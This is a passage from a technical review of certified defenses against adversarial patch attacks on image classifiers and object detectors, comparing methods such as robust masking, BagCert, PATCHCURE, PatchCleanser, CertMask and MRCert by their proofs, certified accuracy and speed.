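| Both images, dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Without an attack, robust masking removes the strongest pair for each class. This leaves "cat" with 23 points and "dog" with 6 in image A, and "cat" with 17 and "dog" with 6 in image B. Both images are correctly classified as "cat".

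For the certificate, the upper bound for "dog" is 10 minus the pair under the patch, and this bound is at most 9. In image A, no pair of "cat" scores adds up to more than 9, so removing two pairs leaves at least $32-9-9=14$ points. This is more than the upper bound for "dog", so "cat" wins wherever the patch lies, and image A is certified.

In image B, a patch over positions 3 and 4 can erase 15 points of evidence for "cat". The defense then removes the strongest remaining pair, positions 7 and 8, which takes away another 11 and leaves 6. "Dog" can keep 9 points, so the check fails. An attacker who could choose the scores freely could succeed by giving "dog" 50 points at each corrupted position. The defense would remove those 100 points and leave the 9 clean ones, and "dog" would win 9 to 6. A real patch may be unable to produce such scores, because its pixels have to pass through the network,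 but the certificate doesn't take this possible limit into account.

Plain averaging gives both clean images the same result, 32 points against 10, but the evidence for "cat" is spread more widely in one than in the other.

### What masking costs and where it fails

Xiang and colleagues tested how well BagNet-17 classifies ImageNette images when some of its features are missing. They removed one 6 by 6 window of features at a time, trying every possible position, and classified each image from the remaining features. Average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.9% without any removal. At least one window position produced a wrong label for 7.3% of the images, compared with 4.1% that were misclassified without any removal.

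Training can spread the evidence more widely. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues trained the BagNet for another 20 epochs while masking the window with the most evidence for the correct class, so the network had to use evidence from other windows. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, this raised certified accuracy from 31.7% to 47.3% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Even without the extra training, certified accuracy was far above Clipped BagNet's 9.3%, so the training explains only part of the difference between the two rules. When they replaced the vote over column bands with robust masking on the same trained network, the gain was much smaller, from 56.2% to 57.7%.

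If the window is too small, the proof fails more severely than under clipping or voting. All the inequalities assume that the corrupted window is one that the defense can remove. If the patch in the example corrupts three positions instead of two, the attacker can give "dog" 50 points at each, and 50 points remain after the defense removes two positions. Because the scores have no upper limit, a single corrupted feature outside the mask can decide the label. With BagNet-17, this can happen if the patch is only one pixel wider than assumed, or if the window is computed with a stride of 16 instead of 8, which shrinks it from 6 by 6 to 3 by 3.

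Overestimating the patch size is much safer than underestimating it. On ImageNette, a mask large enough for a 4.5% patch still certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. The defender must also know the patch's shape, because the window has a separate size along each axis. When the window matched the patch, certified accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 80.7% across nine rectangular patches of about 2,200 pixels, ranging from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16.

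Two patches can be too far apart for one window to cover. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a larger window that contains both or, if that window would be too large, removing the individual features with the most evidence wherever they are. The upper bound for the wrong classes still holds in the second approach, but the correct class may lose more evidence because the defense can now remove that class's strongest features from anywhere on the map.

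### BagCert and training for the certificate

The voting certificate ignores where the votes lie. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the loss with eleven bands in a row, in which two correct predictions alternate with one wrong one:

$$C\;C\;W\;C\;C\;W\;C\;C\;W\;C\;C$$

The count is 8 to 3, a lead of 5. If the patch can corrupt three neighbouring bands, the voting rule requires a lead of more than 6. But any three neighbours include one prediction that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct ones. The worst possible result is 6 to 5, so the prediction is safe.

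*BagCert* closes this gap. It is the defense that Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, built from a network much like a BagNet. Its last step turns every local score into 1 if it is at least zero and into 0 otherwise, so each position votes for or against every class. Let $\Delta_{i,c}$ be the vote for the correct class at position $i$ minus the vote for class $c$, which is −1, 0 or 1. If a patch at location $l$ can corrupt the positions $R(l)$, the certificate requires

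$$\sum_{i\notin R(l)}\Delta_{i,c}>|R(l)|\quad\text{for every rival } c \text{ and location } l.$$

This is the general inequality with $B=1$. In the row of eleven bands, the eight unaffected predictions give a lead of 4, which exceeds 3. Replacing the voting certificate with this one raised the certified accuracy of the same trained networks by about 3 percentage points, without changing any prediction.

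The check is fast because the corrupted positions form a rectangle, and a table of running totals over the map gives the sum over any rectangle with four lookups. The network doesn't need to run again for each patch location.

Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network for the certificate directly. If the patch corrupts at most $R$ of the $N$ positions, a lead of more than $2R$ is always sufficient. They treated $R$ as uniformly distributed up to some maximum $R_{\max}$ and minimised the expected share of failed certificates. The integral reduces to a simple loss:

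$$L=-\min\Big(\min_{c\neq y}\frac1N\sum_{i}\Delta_{i,c},\;M\Big),\qquad M=\frac{2R_{\max}}{N}.$$

Training pushes the average lead over the strongest competing class up to $M$, but not beyond. The step from scores to votes has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the training, so Metzen and Yatsura used the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve in the backward pass.

Their best CIFAR-10 model has a receptive field of 7 pixels, a stride of 1 and $M=0.5$. It reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches, each of which can corrupt 11 by 11, or 121, of the 1,024 positions. $M=0.5$ corresponds to a patch that corrupts a quarter of the map, or 256 positions. A 10 by 10 patch can corrupt that many, since $(10+7-1)^2=256$. Without retraining, the same model still certified a non-trivial share of images against patches up to that size.

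Metzen and Yatsura then varied the patch's shape while keeping its area at 24 pixels. Their model, *BagCert*, certified at least 40% of the images for every shape. The vote over columns certified almost none when the patch was 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high. With columns 4 pixels wide, a 24-pixel-wide patch touches 27 of the 32 columns, so certification would require a lead of 54 votes, but there are only 32 votes. A 12-pixel-wide patch touches 15 columns and requires a lead of 30. Long patches also weaken *BagCert*, but less, because the 24 by 1 patch can corrupt only 30 by 7 positions, about a fifth of the map.

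A certificate for 5 by 5 patches therefore doesn't cover a 24 by 1 patch, even though that patch has fewer pixels, so the defender has to check every shape of interest. Each corrupted position missing from $R(l)$ can reduce the lead by up to 2, so a small undercount invalidates the certificates of images whose lead barely passes the check, but not those of images with a large lead. For two patches, the defender has to check every pair of locations or require a total lead of more than twice the combined number of corrupted positions.

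### Double masking on a feature map

Robust masking fails on some images because it can mask a different region for each class. In image B, the mask for "dog" covers the attacker's scores, while the mask for "cat" removes clean evidence. Double masking, which *PatchCleanser* introduced for images, applies the same mask to all classes. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues apply double masking to a feature map.

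The method needs a set of masks such that, wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers every feature it can corrupt. A mask sets the features under it to zero. The classifier then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask on its own and predict a label from the remaining features. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the majority label and the masks that led to a different one.
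3. Take each of these dissenting masks in turn, keep it in place, and add every mask from the set as a second mask. If all the resulting predictions agree, return the dissenting mask's label.
4. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the clean feature map gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

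To see why this is sufficient, let $m^*$ be a mask that covers all the corrupted features. Under $m^*$, the attacked and clean feature maps are identical, so any combination that includes $m^*$ gives the correct label. If all first-round predictions agree, they match the prediction under $m^*$ and are correct. If the majority is wrong, $m^*$ is a dissenting mask, and it passes the second round because all its combinations give the correct label. A dissenting mask with a wrong label can't pass, because adding $m^*$ changes its prediction to the correct one. If the majority is right, every dissenting mask has a wrong label and fails, so the classifier returns the majority label.

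In image B, the attack that defeated robust masking no longer works. Under six of the seven possible masks, at least one of the attacker's 50-point scores remains and the prediction is "dog". Under the mask over positions 3 and 4, the prediction is "cat", by 17 points to 9. In the second round, the classifier keeps this mask and adds each of the seven in turn. "Cat" wins every time, so the classifier returns "cat". The narrowest win is 6 to 5, when the second mask covers positions 7 and 8. The clean scores also give "cat" for every pair of masks, so image B is certified.

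More generally, suppose both methods use the same windows, the same non-negative scores and a plain sum, and robust masking runs with $T=0$. If the correct class wins after losing its scores from two windows while the rival loses its scores from only one, it also wins when the rival loses both. Double masking therefore certifies every image that robust masking certifies with a strict lead, and sometimes more. In *PATCHCURE*'s ImageNet tests, double masking certified considerably more images than robust masking on the same types of network.

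The number of masks depends on the feature map. In the version of ViT-SRF with strips of 14 by 2 tokens, a 32-pixel patch touches at most two neighbouring strips out of seven, so six masks cover all the possibilities and certification requires checking 21 combinations. On BagNet-17's 26 by 26 map, a 6 by 6 mask has 441 positions and certification requires checking 97,461 combinations. Each combination needs little computation if only average pooling and a linear classifier follow the feature map, because the computer can subtract the masked scores from the total.

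A designer can also use fewer, larger masks. If the mask moves $j$ features at a time, it must be $w+j-1$ features wide to cover every patch. With $j=4$, the mask on BagNet-17's map is 9 by 9 and needs 36 positions. In a test on one of the *PATCHCURE* models, using fewer masks made the defense faster but reduced both clean and certified accuracy.

The proof doesn't require additive scores, so the part of the network after the masks can have any architecture. *PATCHCURE* can therefore place the masks in the middle of a network. The layers before the masks have small receptive fields, and the layers after them can use global attention because the mask has removed the corrupted features before their influence can spread. If the masks are placed on the image itself, the method becomes *PatchCleanser*.

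The guarantee requires one mask that covers all the corrupted features. If the designer underestimates the patch size, the receptive field or the number of features per pixel, every masked prediction may still be influenced by corrupted features, and the predictions can all agree on a wrong label. To handle two patches, the procedure replaces each mask with a pair of masks, and certification has to cover combinations of four. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with two 32 by 32 patches. Certified accuracy for ViT-SRF with 2 by 2 groups was 34.9%, compared with 46.8% for one patch.

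### Catching objects that a patch hides

An object detector has many outputs instead of one label, so these certificates don't apply to it directly. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal leave an ordinary detector unchanged and use a robust classifier to check it for missed objects. The system has three parts:

- The base detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, draws boxes around objects. It is accurate on clean images but has no protection against patches.
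- The objectness predictor estimates for each location whether any object is present. Xiang and Mittal build it from robust image classifiers such as a clipped BagNet.
- The objectness explainer compares the two. If a box accounts for every cluster of locations that seem to contain an object, the system returns the base detector's boxes. If a cluster has no box, it raises an alert.

Clipping limits how much a patch can change each feature, and the patch can change only a limited number of features, so its total effect on the predictor is bounded. If the evidence for an object at some location exceeds the evidence for background by more than this bound, the patch can't make the location look empty. An attacker may still make the base detector miss the object, but the predictor still marks the location, and the system raises an alert because the detector has no box there.

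On clean images, the system ignores the mismatch and returns the box when the predictor misses an object that the base detector finds, but it raises a false alert when the predictor marks an empty location. Xiang and Mittal therefore tuned the predictor so that most of its errors are misses. This let them use a robust classifier with poor clean accuracy while losing less than 1% of the detector's clean performance on the PASCAL VOC, MS COCO and KITTI datasets. However, an object the predictor misses has no guarantee.

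The guarantee applies to each certified object individually. The system either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert, whatever the patch contains and wherever the threat model allows it to be placed. Xiang and Mittal treat patches on the object, near it and far from it as separate cases. Because the receptive fields are small, a sufficiently distant patch cannot affect the features over the object.

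An alert doesn't recover the missing box, so a self-driving car would need to respond safely, for example by slowing down. An attacker may also be able to trigger alerts by making an empty location look like an object. The proof covers attacks that hide objects, but not those that change an object's label. Xiang and Mittal consider hiding more serious, since a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop. When the label matters, they suggest passing the detected region to a robust classifier. As with the clipped BagNet, the certificate assumes a single patch no larger than the stated size and a correct count of the features it can corrupt.

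## Judging the defense by certified accuracy, clean accuracy and cost

Certified accuracy allows fairer comparisons between defenses than attack results do, because it doesn't depend on how hard an attacker tried. The proofs still have to cover the same patches, so a figure for one square can't be compared with a figure for two squares, a long strip or a smaller square. The figures in this section are for one square patch at any position, usually 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image.

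Certified accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Xiang and colleagues tested one PATCHCURE design on three sets of small images enlarged to 224 pixels. It certified 70.3% of images from CIFAR-10, 40.2% from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 33.8% from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy was 95.7% on SVHN and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, so SVHN's lower certified accuracy doesn't come from its images being harder to classify. Two masks can probably hide a digit more easily than a whole animal or vehicle.

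Training also affects these figures. The original *PatchCleanser* figures are slightly higher than the ones Xiang and colleagues measured, because its networks had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. Differences in training can also make older methods look worse than they are. Levine and Feizi's vote over column bands, known as derandomized smoothing, appears in most comparisons with a certified accuracy of 14.0% on ImageNet. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports 18.3% with the same type of network and the same column width, largely because training stopped earlier. It reports about 27% with columns 37 pixels wide instead of 19.

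Speeds are even harder to compare because researchers timed the same defense under different conditions. Salman and colleagues used an A100 graphics card and batches of 1,024 images, excluding loading time. The version with the highest clean accuracy took about 62 times as long as an ordinary ViT-B. Xiang and colleagues timed the same version on a smaller card in batches of four, including loading time, and found that it took about 240 times as long as ViT-B.

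Some defenses recover the correct label, while others only raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an alarm-only defense from 2020, masks each part of the image in turn. It returns the label if all the predictions agree and raises an alarm otherwise. If every masked copy of the clean image gets the correct label, the defense will either return that label or raise an alarm under attack, because at least one mask covers the patch completely and the prediction for that copy stays correct. With a ViT-B, this weaker guarantee holds for 74.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1% for recovery by *PatchCleanser*. Clean accuracy is also 74.3%, because an alarm on a clean image counts as an error.

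### ImageNet results for a 2% square patch

Xiang and colleagues compared the defenses that recover a label and scale to ImageNet. They measured all speeds on one RTX A4000 card. For BagCert, ECViT and ViP, which had no public code, they copied the accuracies from the original papers and timed their own implementations.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
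| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PATCHCURE, BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| PATCHCURE, BagNet-33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 136.8 |
| PATCHCURE, BagNet-45 | 72.4% | 34.9% | 132.5 |
| PATCHCURE, 2 × 2 attention | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PATCHCURE, 14 × 1 attention | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
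| PATCHCURE, 14 × 2 attention | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Smoothed ViT, fast | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP, fast | 75.3% | 38.3% | 7.7 |
| ViP, most robust | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCleanser, fast | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

BagNet-45 has 45-pixel windows. A second table in the same paper swaps the certified figures for BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, so the order of those two is uncertain.

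Among defenses that process more than 100 images a second, certified accuracy rose from 7.1% for Clipped BagNet to 47.1% for PATCHCURE. Both the network and the aggregation rule contributed. The original PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0%. Xiang and colleagues got 33.0% when they applied PatchGuard's robust masking to their 2 by 2 transformer, and double masking with the same type of network reached 46.8%. The change of rule therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 26.0% to 46.8%.

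The choice of rule matters even more when each feature depends on a large part of the image. With 14 by 2 strips, certified accuracy was 23.1% under robust masking and 44.2% under double masking. With BagNet-45, it was 16.0% under robust masking and about 35% under double masking.

### Masking the input of an ordinary network

Unlike a BagNet, PatchCleanser leaves the network's receptive fields wide and masks parts of the image before it enters the network. Double masking works as it does on a feature map, except that each masked copy of the image goes through the whole network. The method works with any classifier, and the designer doesn't have to calculate receptive fields.

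A mask on the image has to cover only the patch, not the extra margin that a receptive field adds. For a 32-pixel patch, a 6 by 6 grid of masks spaced 33 pixels apart needs masks 64 pixels wide, with the last row and column moved in to fit the image. Each mask covers 8% of the image, and two together hide at most 16%. A 3 by 3 grid needs only nine masks instead of 36, but each must be 96 pixels wide, and two can hide 37% of the image. Grid size is the main setting that trades robustness for speed.

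PatchCleanser's most robust version certifies 61.1% of the images, compared with 44.2% to 47.1% for PATCHCURE's three local-attention versions. One possible reason is that PatchCleanser uses an ordinary network, which recognises more of the clean images. Another is that its masks may hide less of the image. PATCHCURE can be used to separate these effects because its masks can be placed before the first attention layer as well as after the last. When they are placed before the first, all twelve layers use global attention, and the three versions should differ only in the shape of their masks.

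| Attention groups or mask units | Most that two masks hide | Certified, all layers local | Certified, all layers global | Images a second, local and global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 tokens | 57% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 189.9 and 19.7 |
| 14 × 1 tokens | 43% | 47.1% | 53.8% | 182.0 and 8.3 |
| 2 × 2 tokens | 16% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 158.1 and 2.0 |

With 14 by 2 strips, global attention adds only 3.6 points, because two masks still hide more than half of the image. Small masks alone don't help much either. In the local versions, smaller groups reduce the area the masks hide but also leave less information in each token's group, and the two effects roughly cancel. Only the combination of small masks and global attention exceeds 60%. That version is practically the same defense as PatchCleanser, with nearly identical accuracy and speed.

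PatchCleanser also has the advantage with a convolutional network. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, it certified 53.1% of the images, about nine points more than the best BagNet version of PATCHCURE. Its clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50 without a defense.

PatchCleanser's drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. Its most robust version uses 1,205 billion operations per image, 68 times as many as a single pass through ViT-B. It takes 461 milliseconds per image, while PATCHCURE with 14 by 2 strips takes 10. The three local-attention versions process 75 to 90 times as many images per second as PatchCleanser. Among convolutional networks, the BagNet versions process only 11 to 13 times as many as PatchCleanser with ResNet-50. These speeds are for clean images. The defense usually takes longer when a patch succeeds, because the first-round predictions disagree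 and it has to run the second round.

PatchCleanser shows that a model with global attention can have certified robustness. If a mask removes the patch before the first attention layer, the attacked and clean images produce identical tokens, so attention can mix the tokens without spreading the patch's influence.

Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP rely on the same fact, but they hide nearly all of the image instead of a small area. Each prediction uses one narrow band, and attention is global only within that band. Salman and colleagues kept the voting rule and the 19-pixel columns fixed and replaced a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. Certified accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.6% and clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5%. They suggest that global attention helps because a transformer can attend directly to the few visible tokens, while a convolutional network has to process the blank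 area and widen its receptive field layer by layer.

With ViT-B, Salman and colleagues widened the columns from 19 to 37 pixels at test time only. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy stayed at about 38%. The patch can overlap 68 of the 224 wider columns instead of 50, so the winning class needs a larger lead in votes. But each wider column shows more of the object, so the model classifies it more reliably.

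### Moving the split between narrow and wide layers

PATCHCURE can also place the masks between these two extremes. The local layers before the masks then run once per image, and the global layers after them run once for every masked copy. If the network has $L$ layers, $k$ of them before the masks, and the first round uses $n$ masks, the image needs about

$$k+n(L-k)$$

layer passes in that round. With 14 by 2 strips there are six masks. Placing them after the ninth of twelve layers therefore takes 27 layer passes instead of 12, or 2.25 times as many. Xiang and colleagues counted 2.8 times as many operations, perhaps because some images also need a second round.

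| Local layers before the masks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

Making a single layer global adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy, nearly half of the total gain, and cuts the speed by 43%. Making the other eleven global adds only 1.9 points. The last three steps in the table add almost no protection, probably because the masks are strip-shaped. Raising certified accuracy well above 50% requires changing the masks as well as the split, and smaller masks mean more copies to process.

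A larger network is another way to use the extra time. ViT-L has 24 layers, and a fully local version with 14 by 2 strips reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58 images a second. ViT-B with nine local layers runs at the same speed and is slightly less accurate, but it uses less than half the memory. A larger network can therefore make up part of the accuracy lost to narrow receptive fields.

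Xiang and colleagues recommend the latest split that meets the speed requirement and the smallest receptive field that gives acceptable clean accuracy. Both recommendations assume the designer knows how large a patch to expect.

### Larger patches and the charge of brittleness

Xiang and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy for patches up to 192 pixels wide. The version with 14 by 2 strips lost accuracy fastest as patches grew, the 2 by 2 version lost it more slowly, and PatchCleanser did best. The fast versions of PATCHCURE still certified more images than Smoothed ViT at almost every patch size.

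The geometry explains the order. A patch 66 pixels wide can touch four of the seven strips. Two masks of four strips each can then hide the whole image. Because the certification check includes this fully masked image, the strip version can certify essentially nothing from that patch size on. With 2 by 2 groups, two masks for the same patch hide at most 31 of the 49 groups. The vote over 19-pixel columns also has a limit, because a patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m+18$ of the 224 columns, and the required lead exceeds the number of available votes once the patch is 94 pixels wide.

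These limits apply even if the defender knows the patch's size. A different problem arises if the defender underestimates it. Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantee brittle because it disappears for patches even slightly larger than the planned size. They give these certified accuracies on ImageNet:

| Defense | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, built for 1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
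| PatchGuard, built for 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, built for 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel columns | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The criticism of PatchGuard is correct about what can be proved. With a certified accuracy of 0%, some images may still be classified correctly, but the danger is real because one corrupted feature outside PatchGuard's mask can decide the label. A voting defense uses the same trained network and the same votes for every patch size, and only the lead that the winning class needs for a certificate changes.

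A defender can partly answer this criticism by building PatchGuard for the largest patch that seems plausible, since the guarantee then also covers every smaller square. The version built for 3% patches has a certified accuracy of 19.7% at all three sizes, higher than the original derandomized smoothing at any of them, and its clean accuracy is only one point lower than that of the version built for 1% patches. But against a 1% patch, using the 3% version instead of the 1% version lowers certified accuracy from 32.3% to 19.7%.

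PatchCleanser's double masking still requires an estimate of the patch's size and shape, a requirement that Xiang and colleagues list among the limitations of PATCHCURE. Their curves for larger patches don't show that the defense works without this estimate, because each certificate assumes masks large enough for that patch.

The number of votes a patch can affect may also rise in steps as the patch widens. Salman and colleagues tested a version that runs ten times faster because it classifies only every tenth column. Its certified accuracy was 36.9% against both 1% and 2% patches and 31.4% against 3% patches. With 19-pixel columns, the 1% patch (23 pixels wide) and the 2% patch (32 pixels) can each touch five of the classified columns, while the 3% patch (39 pixels) can touch six. The formula in their appendix leaves out the column width and would give five for both the 2% and the 3% patch.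 This is probably a misprint, since their results fit the counts that include column width, but anyone who copied the formula could issue invalid certificates.

### Certified defenses from 2025 and 2026

The highest certified accuracy reported since then comes from CertMask, a defense by Lyu and colleagues. For a ViT and a 2% patch on ImageNet, they report 75.5% for CertMask and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They also quote 64.9% for PatchCleanser with a network trained on deliberately occluded images.

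CertMask uses only one mask per prediction, with no second round of mask pairs. It places the masks so densely that $k$ of them fully cover every possible patch, with $k=6$ in the main experiments. If all predictions agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one class has exactly $k$ votes, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class.

The theorems in the paper establish how many masks this coverage requires, but none of them proves that the voting rule returns the correct label. Suppose six masks completely cover the patch in an attacked image, and all six give the correct label. A seventh mask leaves only a part of the patch that is too small to have any effect, so that prediction is also correct. If the patch makes all the other predictions the same wrong class, the correct class has seven votes instead of six. No class has exactly six votes, so the wrong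 majority wins. This can happen even if the network correctly classifies every masked copy of the clean image.

CertMask's 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% of images that Minority Reports covered with a ViT-B. Minority Reports supports an alarm by checking that every singly masked copy of the clean image gets the correct label, and CertMask's certificate may check only the same condition. The similar figures don't prove this, because the two experiments differ in training and masks. Until someone shows that CertMask's voting rule recovers the label, 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

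The claim that CertMask is faster also needs to be measured, because Lyu and colleagues report no running times. They argue that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square. But CertMask needs many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and $k=6$, their formula gives $42\times28=1{,}176$ masks. PatchCleanser with a 6 by 6 grid needs 36 predictions if they all agree, and at most 666 if they don't.

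Other recent work keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but trains a better classifier for it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used GTSRB, a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. With ordinary training and a 2.4% patch, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the images for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy with the defense was above 93% for both.

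The meaning of a traffic sign often depends on a small symbol in the middle. In the small network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and the network didn't get a certificate for any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered with random pairs of the defense's masks, giving extra weight to the central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50, while clean accuracy with the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The guarantee is unchanged because it depends on the network's predictions, not on how the network was trained.

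They also tested patches optimised against the undefended networks. Under this attack, the normally trained ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of the images correctly without PatchCleanser and 74.6% with it, because the masks caused errors. After the new training, accuracy with the defense was 85.7%.

The improvement over the usual form of PatchCleanser is probably smaller than the one measured here, because the baseline omitted PatchCleanser's normal training on images with random squares cut out. Saxena and colleagues also used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. Even so, the result shows that certified accuracy can depend heavily on training when the architecture, masks and proof stay the same.

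The usual certificates apply to clean test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this gap. PatchCleanser's check can't certify such an image if the patch has changed the network's undefended prediction. Masking the patch restores the correct label, and the resulting disagreement between predictions makes the check fail. The defense may still return the correct label, but without a certificate.

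MRCert applies up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the undefended label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask after which adding two more never changes the prediction, and treats the image as having one patch. To certify an image that is already patched, it requires the prediction to stay the same when three more masks are added after the first. If the input contains at most one patch of the stated size, the certificate guarantees the label that the clean image would have received, which can be wrong.

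The stricter conditions reduce the number of certificates. For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PATCHCURE in the same evaluation. Clean accuracy was about 81% for both. For 15.6% of the images, MRCert can guarantee a certificate for both the clean image and every patched version of it. On 500 images that had actually been attacked, MRCert labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%, while PATCHCURE labelled 62.2% correctly and certified none. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

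Of these three recent defenses, only MRCert still uses a network with small receptive fields. Its experiments use PATCHCURE's local-attention transformer, but its proof relies on masking the image and doesn't require small receptive fields. The transformer's receptive fields probably aren't small throughout either, since PATCHCURE's clean accuracy in those experiments is 81.4%, higher than the 78.3% of its best fully local ViT-B version. CertMask and the traffic-sign defense both mask the input of ordinary networks.
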